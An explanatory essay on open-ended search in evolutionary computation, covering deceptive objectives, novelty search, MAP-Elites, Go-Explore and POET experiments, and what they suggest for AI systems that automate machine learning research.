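# Open-ended search and stepping stones as a model of machine learning discovery

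## What does it mean to treat machine learning research as a search?

Open-endedness is a research field on the border between artificial intelligence and artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated worlds. Its researchers study processes that keep producing new and meaningful things, with no fixed end point. The model case is biological evolution, which *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compared to a single run of a single algorithm lasting several billion years. Programs modelled on evolution run for perhaps a few days before they settle on a solution or get stuck. The field's best-known claim is that people and programs often reach an ambitious goal through intermediate discoveries that look nothing like it, so a search that rewards only visible progress towards the goal will discard those discoveries.

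Machine learning research, the work of finding better ways for programs to learn from data, is fairly literally a search. Researchers try a method, measure how well it does and pick what to try next. This has some practical importance because AI systems now do part of the work, and a system that searches badly could run an enormous number of experiments and still keep trying similar methods.

### The parts of a search

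A search needs a space of candidates, moves from one candidate to another, a record of what has been tried, and a rule for choosing what to pursue.

In machine learning, the candidates are methods, and each method combines several choices. According to *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a researcher jointly chooses a backbone (the main body of the neural network), a loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), ways of altering the training data to add variety, and a training schedule. Older automated tools searched over far fewer choices. Neural architecture search, for instance, varied the network's wiring but not the loss or schedule. An AI system that writes its own code can change all of these together. Like every search, though, it depends on an encoding, the format in which it writes candidates down, and it will never find a method that the format has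 no way to express.

The moves in this search are altering parts and combining them. The computer scientist Jeff Clune listed close to sixty building blocks of machine learning and called the list very partial. His larger proposal, in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), was that algorithms should learn such parts for themselves. Combining parts is harder than listing them, because there are many ways to join them and a version of one part may work well with some parts and badly with others. When a system made of dozens of parts performs poorly, it is also hard to tell which part is causing the problem.

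Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, formally define the memory and the rule. A research task is a tuple (W₀, m, s₀, T), where W₀ is a starting workspace with instructions, data access and the means of evaluation, m is a metric, s₀ is a baseline score and T is a time limit. Each experiment becomes a node in a tree. The node stores the earlier experiment it built on (its parent), the hypothesis, the code, the logs and the score. At every step the system chooses a triple (p, h, c), where p is the parent to build on, h the hypothesis to test and c the code that tests it.

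Systems differ mainly in how they choose p, and *FML-bench* (2026) sorts AI research agents roughly this way. The first version of The AI Scientist, an early example, generated a batch of ideas at the start and pursued each in a separate chain, so nothing learned in one chain reached another. A greedy hill-climber always builds on the best result so far. Tree search can return to an older branch, and evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates to vary and combine. Memory limits all of these methods to some degree. If every experiment has three offspring, the tree holds thousands of experiments by the eighth generation, more than a language model can reliably read at once. Many systems therefore summarise or delete older experiments, and may lose something they need later.

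### How a score can mislead

An objective function is the score a search is designed to raise, such as closeness to a goal or accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test). Rewarding improvement in that score can keep a search from reaching its goal, even though it seems the obvious way to get there. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips one finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them. The wearer has to push them together first, which seems to trap them more firmly.

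Suppose a program searched for a way out of a finger trap and scored each movement by how far the fingers had come out of the tube. A slight pull would score a little better than no movement, and from there no small change would score higher. The program would have reached a local optimum, a candidate that beats all its neighbours although better ones exist farther away. Pushing inwards would score worse than doing nothing, so the program would discard it. But that push is a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two resemble each other. Researchers call this problem deception. A deceptive objective function leads a search into a dead end because the route to the goal first lowers the score. Lehman and Stanley blame the objective function itself, and if they are right, a better way to raise the same score may not help.

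They had in mind the evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of candidates, scores them, copies the high scorers with small random changes (sometimes mixing two of them), and repeats. If the algorithm breeds simulated animals for walking speed, a candidate with a precursor to wings (an example from Stanley and colleagues) walks no faster for having it, so the precursor disappears from the population.

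One remedy is for a person to guide the search through a series of increasingly difficult tasks, each with its own score. But the designer has to know the stepping stones beforehand, which Lehman and Stanley thought difficult or impossible for an ambitious goal. Another remedy is to keep an archive of past candidates, which the search can use to measure novelty or as starting points. Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, uses an archive to reward candidates only for behaving differently from those already found.

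Researchers have long disagreed about how much deception matters in practice. Lehman and Stanley cite some who thought its importance was exaggerated, and also Whitley, who concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those that involve some deception.

Juneja and colleagues give an example from machine learning. On a task that involves sequences, such as text, an untuned Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, scores below an LSTM, an older design. A search led by scores would keep refining LSTMs, although the Transformer might overtake them after tuning.

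The Transformer's low score differs somewhat from the one in the finger trap because it reflects unfinished work, and a few more experiments could raise it. A searcher who could read the logs and see why the run did badly might rescue the idea while still aiming for a higher score. That diagnosis wouldn't help with the finger trap, where pushing inward lowers the score even when done correctly. To find that move, a searcher has to accept a lower score for a while. Better judgement about failed experiments would therefore solve part of the problem that open-endedness researchers describe, and how large a part depends on which kind of low score is common in real research.

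### The adjacent possible

The space being searched can also change during the search. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things one step away from what already exists, and it changes with every discovery. He introduced the idea in 1996 for chemistry, defining it as the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do (quoted in Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues, 2023, *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*). *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ideas and technologies, and describes a walker on a network of points. When the walker reaches a point for the first time, a new part of the network appears that nobody could have foreseen from the previous point.

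Combination makes this set grow fast. A stock of n methods gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 methods give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. Most of the pairs are worthless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on innovation by combination, gives "chicken ice cream" as an example, then assumes for illustration that 1% of pairs are good. The first 100 ideas then yield 49 new ones, rounding down. The resulting stock of 149 makes 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried. If 1% of those are good, they add about 61 more ideas. Without the 49 successes in the stock, there would have been no untried pairs in the second round.

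The calculation depends on its assumptions, especially that the share of good pairs stays at 1% as the stock grows. It also requires a list of parts, and Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, argued that no one can write such a list in advance for living things. His example is an imaginary squirrel whose odd flaps of skin turn out to work as wings when an owl attacks. He allowed that someone might have guessed that use, but said nobody could state beforehand all the uses that all the parts of organisms might one day have. He thought the same was true of technology. If machine learning is like this, counting pairs understates what there is to find, because it leaves out parts that do not exist yet and uses nobody has thought of.

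A search can have many candidates and still make little progress. The economist Martin Weitzman argues in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of new ideas than by the capacity to turn them into usable form. In machine learning, this work takes money and time, because a person or system has to write the code for each hypothesis, train a model, fix the errors and evaluate the result.

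### What automated researchers do in late 2026

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a shift in how these systems work. In one major line of work, an evolutionary loop generates each candidate solution with one or a few calls to a language model and scores it automatically. Newer frameworks give more of the process to coding agents, which are language models with tools. These agents inspect code, implement ideas, run tests and revise their approach over many steps, and often several of them explore different directions. On bounded tasks that a computer can score, the system can run the whole search.

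OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The agents write research code, monitor training runs and fix technical problems, but they still need steering. Over the preceding months, more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

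OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and very little of it was high-level planning. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In search terms, the agents make many of the moves, but people still control the most important part of the selection rule. OpenAI hopes to change this by March 2028 with an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

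### Two forecasts

One forecast is that if such systems also controlled the selection rule, each discovery would open further ones. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) reason in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* that whenever something new comes into existence, a new adjacent possible surrounds it. An automated researcher would then add to its own supply of things to try.

The other forecast is that the systems would crowd into one area and use it up. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, draws on models of innovation in which researchers can exhaust a pool of ideas unless someone adds new connections. Similarly, Stanley and colleagues reported in 2017 that even sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon ran out of new things to find in their search space. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, asks whether recombination across whole economies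 crowds out fundamentally new ideas or whether an expanding set of combinations sustains progress.

The forecasts are not exact opposites, because a space can be rich in ideas while the searchers explore only a small part of it. Suppose 100 methods exist and every system draws on the same 20. Those 20 can be paired in 190 ways, under 4% of the 4,950 pairs possible with all 100. The systems could try all 190 and accurately report that new ideas had become hard to find. Evidence that automated researchers have run out of new ideas in one part of the space therefore does not show that the whole space is exhausted.

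The most important property of the search space is whether successes become parts for later work. In the model of Di Bona and colleagues, linking two known things for the first time makes new pairings possible, just as a wholly new thing creates new possibilities. If machine learning works this way, recombination can keep producing material for further recombination for a long time. The second forecast becomes more likely if only wholly new parts create new possibilities and such parts are rare, if the share of good combinations falls as the stock of parts grows, or if the encoding cannot represent anything beyond the present stock.

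The searcher matters because it affects how varied the proposals are. If all the systems learned from the same papers and each proposes the likeliest next step, a thousand of them may cover little more ground than one. The first forecast would be more likely if the systems started from different places, remembered what the others had tried and could tell a bad idea from a bad first attempt. In a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, however, Ganguli models inventors who move apart to capture new territory, and their inventions become more valuable but harder for other inventors to absorb.

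Selecting candidates purely by score does no harm when every step towards the goal raises the score, and hill-climbing may then be enough. When the score is deceptive, some necessary steps do not raise it, and the same rule discards these stepping stones. An archive that keeps low-scoring candidates counteracts this, but it cannot keep everything, because most combinations are worthless and each one the system pursues requires another experiment. A person or program therefore has to judge which of the unpromising candidates are worth pursuing.

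## Why can searching for novelty beat searching for the goal, and when does it fail?

Novelty search chooses among unpromising candidates by pursuing the ones that behave least like anything seen so far. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the method. Stepping stones are hard to recognise in advance, so Lehman and Stanley used novelty as a stand-in for them. Anything really new might lead to something useful, so the search continues from it.

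### The algorithm, with a small example

The experimenter first decides what counts as behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot stopped and ignored its route. Each candidate is then a point in a behaviour space, the set of outcomes used to tell candidates apart. Two robots that get stuck in the same corner occupy the same point, even if their control programs are very different.

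Next, the program measures how empty the space around each point is. The score is the mean distance from a candidate to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate, μᵢ is its ith nearest neighbour, and k is a number the experimenter chooses by trial and error. The neighbours can come from the current population or the archive.

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a long corridor. The goal is 8 metres ahead, just behind a solid wall, and the only way round begins somewhere behind the robot. Four robots stop at 5, 6, 7 and −4 metres. The archive holds two earlier robots, which stopped at 0 and 4 metres. With k = 2, the scores are:

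| Robot stops at | Distance to goal | Nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | 4 m and 6 m | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 6 m | 2 m | 5 m and 7 m | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 7 m | 1 m | 6 m and 5 m | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |
| −4 m | 12 m | 0 m and 4 m | (4 + 8)/2 = 6 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal would breed from the robot at 7 metres, which is up against the wall, while novelty search would breed from the one that went backwards. If the archive's entry threshold is 3, that robot is also archived, which changes the next generation's scores. Once the original robot has left the population, a new one that stops at −4 has an archived neighbour at distance 0 and another at distance 4, so it scores only 2. A robot that reaches −8 scores 6.

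The rest is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, with the most novel candidates as parents. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop. Versions differ in how they fill the archive. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a version in which the threshold rises when too many candidates enter the archive and falls when too few do. Other versions archive a random sample.

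### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley ran their main tests in 2011 on two simulated mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered a robot that sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley changed only the rule for choosing parents. One rule rewarded a short straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the trial, another rewarded a novel final position, and a control rule chose parents at random. They ran each rule 40 times on each maze.

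Novelty search and goal-seeking search both solved the medium maze in every run, while random selection solved it in 21 runs. Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average (one evaluation is one trial of one robot) and goal-seeking search needed 56,334, although individual runs varied a great deal.

In the hard maze, the robot has to move well away from the goal before it can approach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, goal-seeking search in 3 and random selection in 4. So selecting robots by their distance to the goal worked no better here than selecting them at random.

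Lehman and Stanley chose these mazes because they are deceptive, so the results show how badly an objective function can mislead a search, but not how often it does. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports a broader test, which used 360 randomly generated mazes and evolved small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than goal-seeking or random search. But its success rate fell as the mazes became more complex, and none of the methods reliably solved many of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley took this as tentative evidence that some specific goals may be out of reach for any search that starts from nothing.

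They also tried a harder control problem, a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network received only two signals, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. The behaviour measure was the robot's position at each second, because timing matters in walking.

Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and those from goal-seeking search 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-seeking search 6.8 metres. Both averages are modest for 15 seconds of walking, and the gap between them is much smaller than in the hard maze. The kinds of movement differed more, with about 80% of the novelty runs finding a rhythmic gait and over 40% of the goal-seeking runs settling on movements of fewer than four steps.

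Lehman and Stanley explain this by pointing out that early robots fall over. Scoring robots by distance favours the one that falls farthest forward, but falling farther does little to prepare a robot for walking. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and be discarded. Under novelty search, each way of falling soon stops being new, and eventually a robot has to stay upright to do anything different.

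### The maze without its outer walls

Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search, which had solved the original maze in 39 of 40 runs, solved this one in only 5 of 100. Goal-seeking search solved it in 2 of 100, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

In the corridor example, a robot that stopped at −8 metres scored 6. If the corridor never ends, the next robot can stop at −12, where its nearest neighbours are 4 and 8 metres away, and score 6 again. The search can keep earning this reward forever by sending each robot a little farther in the same direction, even if the robots learn nothing. In the closed maze, robots soon reach the easy places, and later ones must learn to avoid walls and pass through gaps to end up anywhere new.

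The walls therefore accounted for part of the success that people might credit to the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley thought physics helped in the same way in the walking experiment, since a body with a few joints can move in only so many ways. They doubted that novelty search would suit pattern classification, a standard machine learning task in which a program sorts data into categories, because nothing comparable limits the possible behaviours. The problem would be worse for machine learning research as a whole. A system rewarded only for trying unfamiliar methods could keep adding pointless steps to a training program, and each version would be new.

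Goal-seeking search did no better than novelty search in the open maze, so novelty search's failure there gives little reason to return to the objective function. One remedy is a minimal criterion, which assigns a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a basic test, however unusual it is. In the open maze, the test might be whether the robot finished inside the maze. This limits the search again, but the experimenter has to know where to set the limit.

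### Choosing what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley found that the size of the behaviour space alone explains little about when novelty search fails. In one test they recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gives a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, and novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze about as fast as before. In another, they laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Performance dropped only on the coarsest grids. With 16 squares, the search still succeeded, but it took 117,107 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as usual.

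Merging behaviours by their distance from the goal did much more harm. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by this distance, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end then counts as the same as one on the correct path at an equal distance. If the search finds the dead end first, the robot on the correct path is no longer novel, and the search may lose that stepping stone.

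Kistemaker and Whiteson made this idea more precise by asking how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach each level of performance. Two candidates should count as the same behaviour if their prospects are similar, because exploring from both wastes effort, and as different behaviours otherwise.

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on a 100 by 100 grid, where the task was to move a point from one corner to the opposite one. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal, so matching squares on either side have the same prospects of reaching the goal. Treating those squares as the same cut the average number of evaluations from 63,440 to 27,427. When they instead folded the grid along the other diagonal, they merged squares near the start with squares near the goal. The behaviour space was just as small, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

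Irrelevant detail also hurt the search. When three extra points that had nothing to do with the task counted as behaviour, 29 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest why this may not contradict the 400-dimensional result. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlate strongly with its final one, so recording them adds few real differences, whereas the extra points on the grid moved independently.

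Choosing a behaviour measure therefore takes some knowledge of the problem, though perhaps less than designing a good objective function. The experimenter must know which features matter but needn't know how they lead to success. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. A robot's final position is some evidence of its ability to navigate, but the direction it faces is not, because it can face any direction by turning on the spot.

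In harder cases, even experts can misjudge which behaviour measure will work. Kistemaker and Whiteson built a star-shaped maze and found that, contrary to their prediction, recording eight positions worked much better than recording only the last one. They could only speculate about why, and concluded that finding a good behaviour measure may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticises novelty search on similar grounds, arguing that what it explores and how diverse its results are depend on the beliefs of whoever defined behaviour.

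This criticism seems right. The maze results show only that a search can succeed without a measure of progress when someone has already supplied a good measure of difference. Such a measure is easy to choose for a robot in a maze, but it isn't obvious whether to compare two machine learning methods by their code, their accuracy, the errors they make or the ideas behind them.

### Is novelty search exhaustive search in disguise?

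Novelty search doesn't have to try every network that leads a robot to a given corner of a maze, because it stops rewarding them after the first few. Critics suspected that it succeeds only because mazes are small enough to search exhaustively. Lehman and Stanley raised this objection themselves in 2008 and replied that the number of possible networks is effectively infinite, while the number of places where a robot can stop is manageable.

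They also noted that simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones, because NEAT begins with small networks. A robot that reaches a new part of the maze usually has some ability, such as avoiding walls, that its descendants inherit.

Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, tested the claim about inherited ability. They took 50 robots that novelty search had evolved to solve the hard maze and put them into a larger maze with a different layout, where a memorised route would have run them into walls. Before any further evolution, these robots covered significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks. Velez and Clune then evolved both groups towards each of 14 goal positions, and the experienced group reached 10 of them significantly faster. The advantage remained when the random networks had as many neurons as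 the evolved ones, so size alone does not explain it.

They also compared these robots with 50 that had solved the hard maze under goal-seeking search, and found little difference in skill. Producing those 50 had taken 306 runs. On this evidence, novelty search produced capable robots much more reliably but did not make them better explorers. The experiment covered only one new maze, but it counts against the idea that novelty search finds solutions by trying networks blindly.

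A later paper, *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2019), partly supports the critics. It argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space. It visits every region of possible outcomes about equally often, so it doesn't favour the region that contains the goal.

That is still very different from picking networks at random. The program can't choose a final position directly. It can only alter a network and see where the robot ends up, and random networks leave most robots near the start. If the final positions were spread evenly over a maze divided into 2,500 squares, a robot would end up in any given square once in 2,500 trials on average. Random selection, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, reached the goal of the hard maze in only 4 of 40 runs. Novelty search spreads the final positions more evenly.

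The 2020 follow-up by Doncieux and colleagues examined what happens after the search reaches the edges of the space. They generated thousands of offspring from each candidate and counted how many regions those offspring reached. Under novelty search, this number rose and stayed high. No region is ever filled perfectly evenly, so the scores keep shifting, and candidates do well when their offspring move easily between regions.

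Researchers still disagree about the archive's role in novelty search. Lehman and Stanley said that it keeps the search from returning to areas it has already explored. They also found that a small archive was enough, since the search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs with the archive capped at 250 entries. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, call the usual explanation incomplete. They argue that returning to explored areas is often useful and that an archive can make it possible. In their simplified examples, a key effect of the archive is to correct biases that would otherwise lead the search to neglect parts of the space.

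Uniform coverage is a good outcome in a closed maze, where most places are worth visiting once. But if most combinations in a space of machine learning methods are worthless, uniform coverage would mean searching the bad regions as much as the good ones, so the search also needs some judgement of quality.

### Quality diversity

Even with a perfect behaviour measure, novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggested passing its best finds to an ordinary optimiser, or rewarding novelty and performance together. But comparing the whole population on a single performance score brings back some of the original problem, because candidates in high-scoring regions again displace the rest.

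Quality diversity methods avoid this by making candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) defines the task as dividing the behaviour space into niches and finding the best possible candidate for each. All niches count equally, including those where even the best candidate is poor.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this in a few lines of code. The experimenter divides the behaviour space into a grid of bins, and each bin has room for one candidate. After some random candidates have filled the first bins, the program repeats a short loop:

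1. Pick a filled bin at random and copy its candidate with small changes.
2. Test the offspring, recording both its behaviour and its quality.
3. Find the bin that matches its behaviour.
4. Store it there if the bin is empty or if it is better than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

In the corridor example, the robot that went back to −4 metres would keep its bin even with the worst score of the four, because none of the others stopped there. It would also be as likely as any other robot to produce the next offspring. The grid is both the archive and the population, so the search can return to an old discovery at any time.

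Pugh and colleagues tested MAP-Elites and several relatives on mazes with many possible routes. They wanted robots that differed in the direction they mostly faced during each fifth of the trial. Four directions over five periods give 4⁵ = 1,024 bins. On a small maze, most runs of MAP-Elites filled nearly every bin with a robot that reached the goal. In three of the 20 runs, however, every bin was full but many of the robots were still driving around inside the main dead end.

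These failures are deception on a smaller scale. MAP-Elites discards a worse robot even when it is the only route to a better one in the same bin. Pugh and colleagues gave each bin a second place, which a lower-scoring robot had a 30% chance of taking. On two harder mazes, with robots sorted into bins by where they stopped, this version made significantly more progress than the original.

The harder mazes also showed that quality diversity needs a suitable behaviour measure as much as novelty search does. Every method that used the robots' final position was better at reaching the goal than plain goal-seeking search, while every method that sorted them only by the direction they faced was worse. Using both measures generally gave the best collections, because final position helped the search out of dead ends and direction supplied the variety that the experimenters wanted.

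So a researcher who wants one kind of diversity may need another kind to get it. For example, a collection of machine learning methods sorted by model size might be interesting to look at, but the sorting may not help preserve the steps towards a better method.

### Goal switching and Go-Explore

In MAP-Elites, an offspring often falls in a different bin from its parent, and it replaces that bin's current solution if it performs better. This is a simple form of goal switching, which means trying a solution developed for one problem on another and keeping it there if it does better. Evolving each solution separately would prevent such transfers. POET, a system that invents its own problems, also depends on goal switching.

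Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune explored the idea with pictures in *Innovation Engines* (2015). Searching for new pictures poses the same difficulty as the open maze. Two screens of random static can differ in every pixel, so a search for new arrangements of pixels could produce static forever. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a neural network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each category became a niche, and the network's confidence that a picture belonged there became the quality score.

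Their program altered a stored picture and compared the result with the best picture so far in every category. A descendant of the best picture in one category could therefore become the best in another, and this happened repeatedly. For a wide range of categories, the program found pictures that the network classified with confidence, but it did poorly on breeds of dogs and cats.

This replaced a hand-made measure of difference with a learned one, which helps when nobody can write down what makes two pictures interestingly different. It also made the result depend on the network's scores. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to produce images that fool such networks, so a high score doesn't guarantee a picture that a person would recognise.

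In 2019, Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced Go-Explore, which used an archive of stepping stones to play Atari games in which rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and a program that acts at random almost never gets that far. Earlier programs often received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that such programs tend to forget promising places, or fail to get back to them because they keep trying random actions on the way.

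Go-Explore separates returning to a known state from exploring beyond it. It shrinks each screen to a low-resolution image and treats screens that look the same at that resolution as one cell. Its archive stores a way of reaching each cell. The program chooses a cell, restores the game to that point, takes random actions from there and records any new cells it finds. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route. A second phase trains a neural network to reproduce the best action sequences under slightly varying conditions, since a fixed list of moves could fail if anything changed.

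On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained networks averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best result. Restoring a saved game made this much easier, but a robot in the real world can't do this. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2021, the team also trained a network to return to a chosen cell, which removes the need for saved games.

Using the coarse image as the behaviour measure required little knowledge of any particular game. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead built the cells from information chosen by a person, such as the character's position, the room and the number of keys held, the average score rose to over 650,000. With similar help, Go-Explore became the first program of its kind to score above zero on *Pitfall*, another game with very rare rewards, and averaged almost 60,000 points.

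## Can an algorithm keep inventing problems for itself?

People made all the mazes and games in these experiments. Once a robot has solved its maze, running the program for longer gains little. Evolution has no such stopping point, because it produces new problems along with the solutions. For example, leaves high on a tree are a problem for a hungry animal, and evolution produced both the trees and the giraffes that can reach the leaves. Several researchers in open-endedness have tried to write programs that also produce both problems and solutions.

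### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and maze-solvers together. A solver may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver gets through it. Lehman and Stanley had earlier added a minimal criterion to novelty search to stop robots from wandering off. Brant and Stanley used such a criterion in place of the novelty score, so their method needs no archive or behaviour measure. A single run still produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and solvers that could get through them.

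In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) used a simulated world whose coloured creatures reproduce only if they settle on ground that resembles their own colours. They varied how close the match had to be and ran each simulation for up to 350,000 reproductions. Evolution stagnated when the required match was very close, and also when every creature could reproduce whatever it did. The orderly spread of new forms they were looking for appeared only at intermediate strictness.

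*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses in coevolving mazes. First, solvers get no reward for getting through a maze better than before. Second, a new maze survives only if some solver can already get through it, so the program deletes mazes that are slightly too hard, even if a solver could get through them after a little training. Mazes therefore become harder only by chance.

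### The POET loop

POET trains a separate solver for each problem. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and each solver is a small neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its joints, and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when the walker reached the end with at least 230 points.

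A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. The program then repeats these steps, some of them less often than others:

1. Copy courses whose walkers score at least 200, and randomly alter the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the stairs or the roughness of the ground.
2. Try the parent course's walker on each new course, and keep the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. Anything lower is too hard for now, and anything higher is too easy.
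3. Admit the most novel of the remaining courses. The program measures novelty as novelty search does, from the five nearest courses, past or present, but it compares the lists of numbers that describe them.
4. Train every walker on its own course.
5. Test the walkers on one another's courses, and replace a course's walker with a copy of any visitor that does better.

The last step is goal switching. The population holds at most 20 courses in the main experiments, and when it is full, the oldest course goes into the archive.

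For training, Wang and colleagues used a method called evolution strategies. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a network, one training step is:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

The program makes n = 512 copies of the network, each with a small random change σεᵢ, and scores every copy on the course E. It then moves the network in the direction of the changes that scored well, by an amount that depends on α. The method tests only networks very similar to the current one, so it easily gets stuck in a local optimum.

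### Training directly on the hard courses

Wang and colleagues picked courses that POET had invented and solved and tried to train new walkers on them with the same method. They made five attempts on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all three.

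The failed walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles. One of them slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. A walker that cannot yet jump will probably fall if it tries, and a fall loses 100 points, so standing still scores better. This is deception in the same sense as in the finger trap. The deception depends partly on the size of the penalty, though, and Wang and colleagues did not report how direct training would do with a smaller penalty.

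A step-by-step curriculum was a stronger rival to POET. The walker began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the program moved it to a slightly harder course. With each move, every obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or rising by one step, until it reached its value in the target course. Wang and colleagues tested this curriculum on 18 target courses from three POET runs, making five attempts at each.

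Each target's difficulty grade was the number of thresholds it passed, out of three. The thresholds were 1.2 times the stump height, 2 times the gap width and 4.5 times the roughness in a standard "hardcore" version of the task. The curriculum often solved targets that passed one threshold but failed on those that passed two or three. As the difficulty rose, the closest courses it could solve were further from the target.

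### The kneeling walker

In one episode, training on a harder course helped a walker do better on an easier one. On the flat starting course, the walker had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, the program made a new course by adding small stumps to the flat one, and started a copy of the kneeling walker on it. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, the program tried it on the flat course, where it beat the kneeling original and replaced it. With more training there, it developed a faster gait that used less energy.

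To test whether the detour was necessary, Wang and colleagues switched off the transfers and trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations. It never stood up, and it scored 309. The walker that had learned to stand among the stumps scored 349 after the same number of iterations. Both scores are far above the pass mark of 230, so a researcher who cared only about solving the course would have stopped at the kneeling gait.

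In each of the three runs, the program tried nearly 19,000 times to replace a course's walker with one from another course, and about half of these transfers succeeded. Many probably succeeded by luck, because a walker's score varies from trial to trial. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) later required a newcomer to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The success rate fell from about 50% to 22%, and the program produced courses of the same variety and difficulty using about 80% as much computation.

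Better evidence comes from three runs in which the team disabled transfers. None of those runs solved a course that passed all three difficulty thresholds. Three runs are a small sample, but another group later replicated the work and also found that versions with no transfers, or with random ones, did poorly.

### What the comparison can show

The target courses were all ones that POET had already solved, so its success rate on them was bound to be 100%. Suppose a walker could physically cross 100 courses, and POET solves 30 of them while a direct curriculum solves a different 30. If the targets are drawn from POET's 30, POET solves all of them and the curriculum solves none. Drawing them from the curriculum's 30 would reverse the result.

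Wang and colleagues explained that an algorithm with no set target has to be analysed afterwards, and acknowledged that POET "cannot guarantee reaching a particular preconceived target". They still thought it might be the more promising way to reach one in some kinds of problem.

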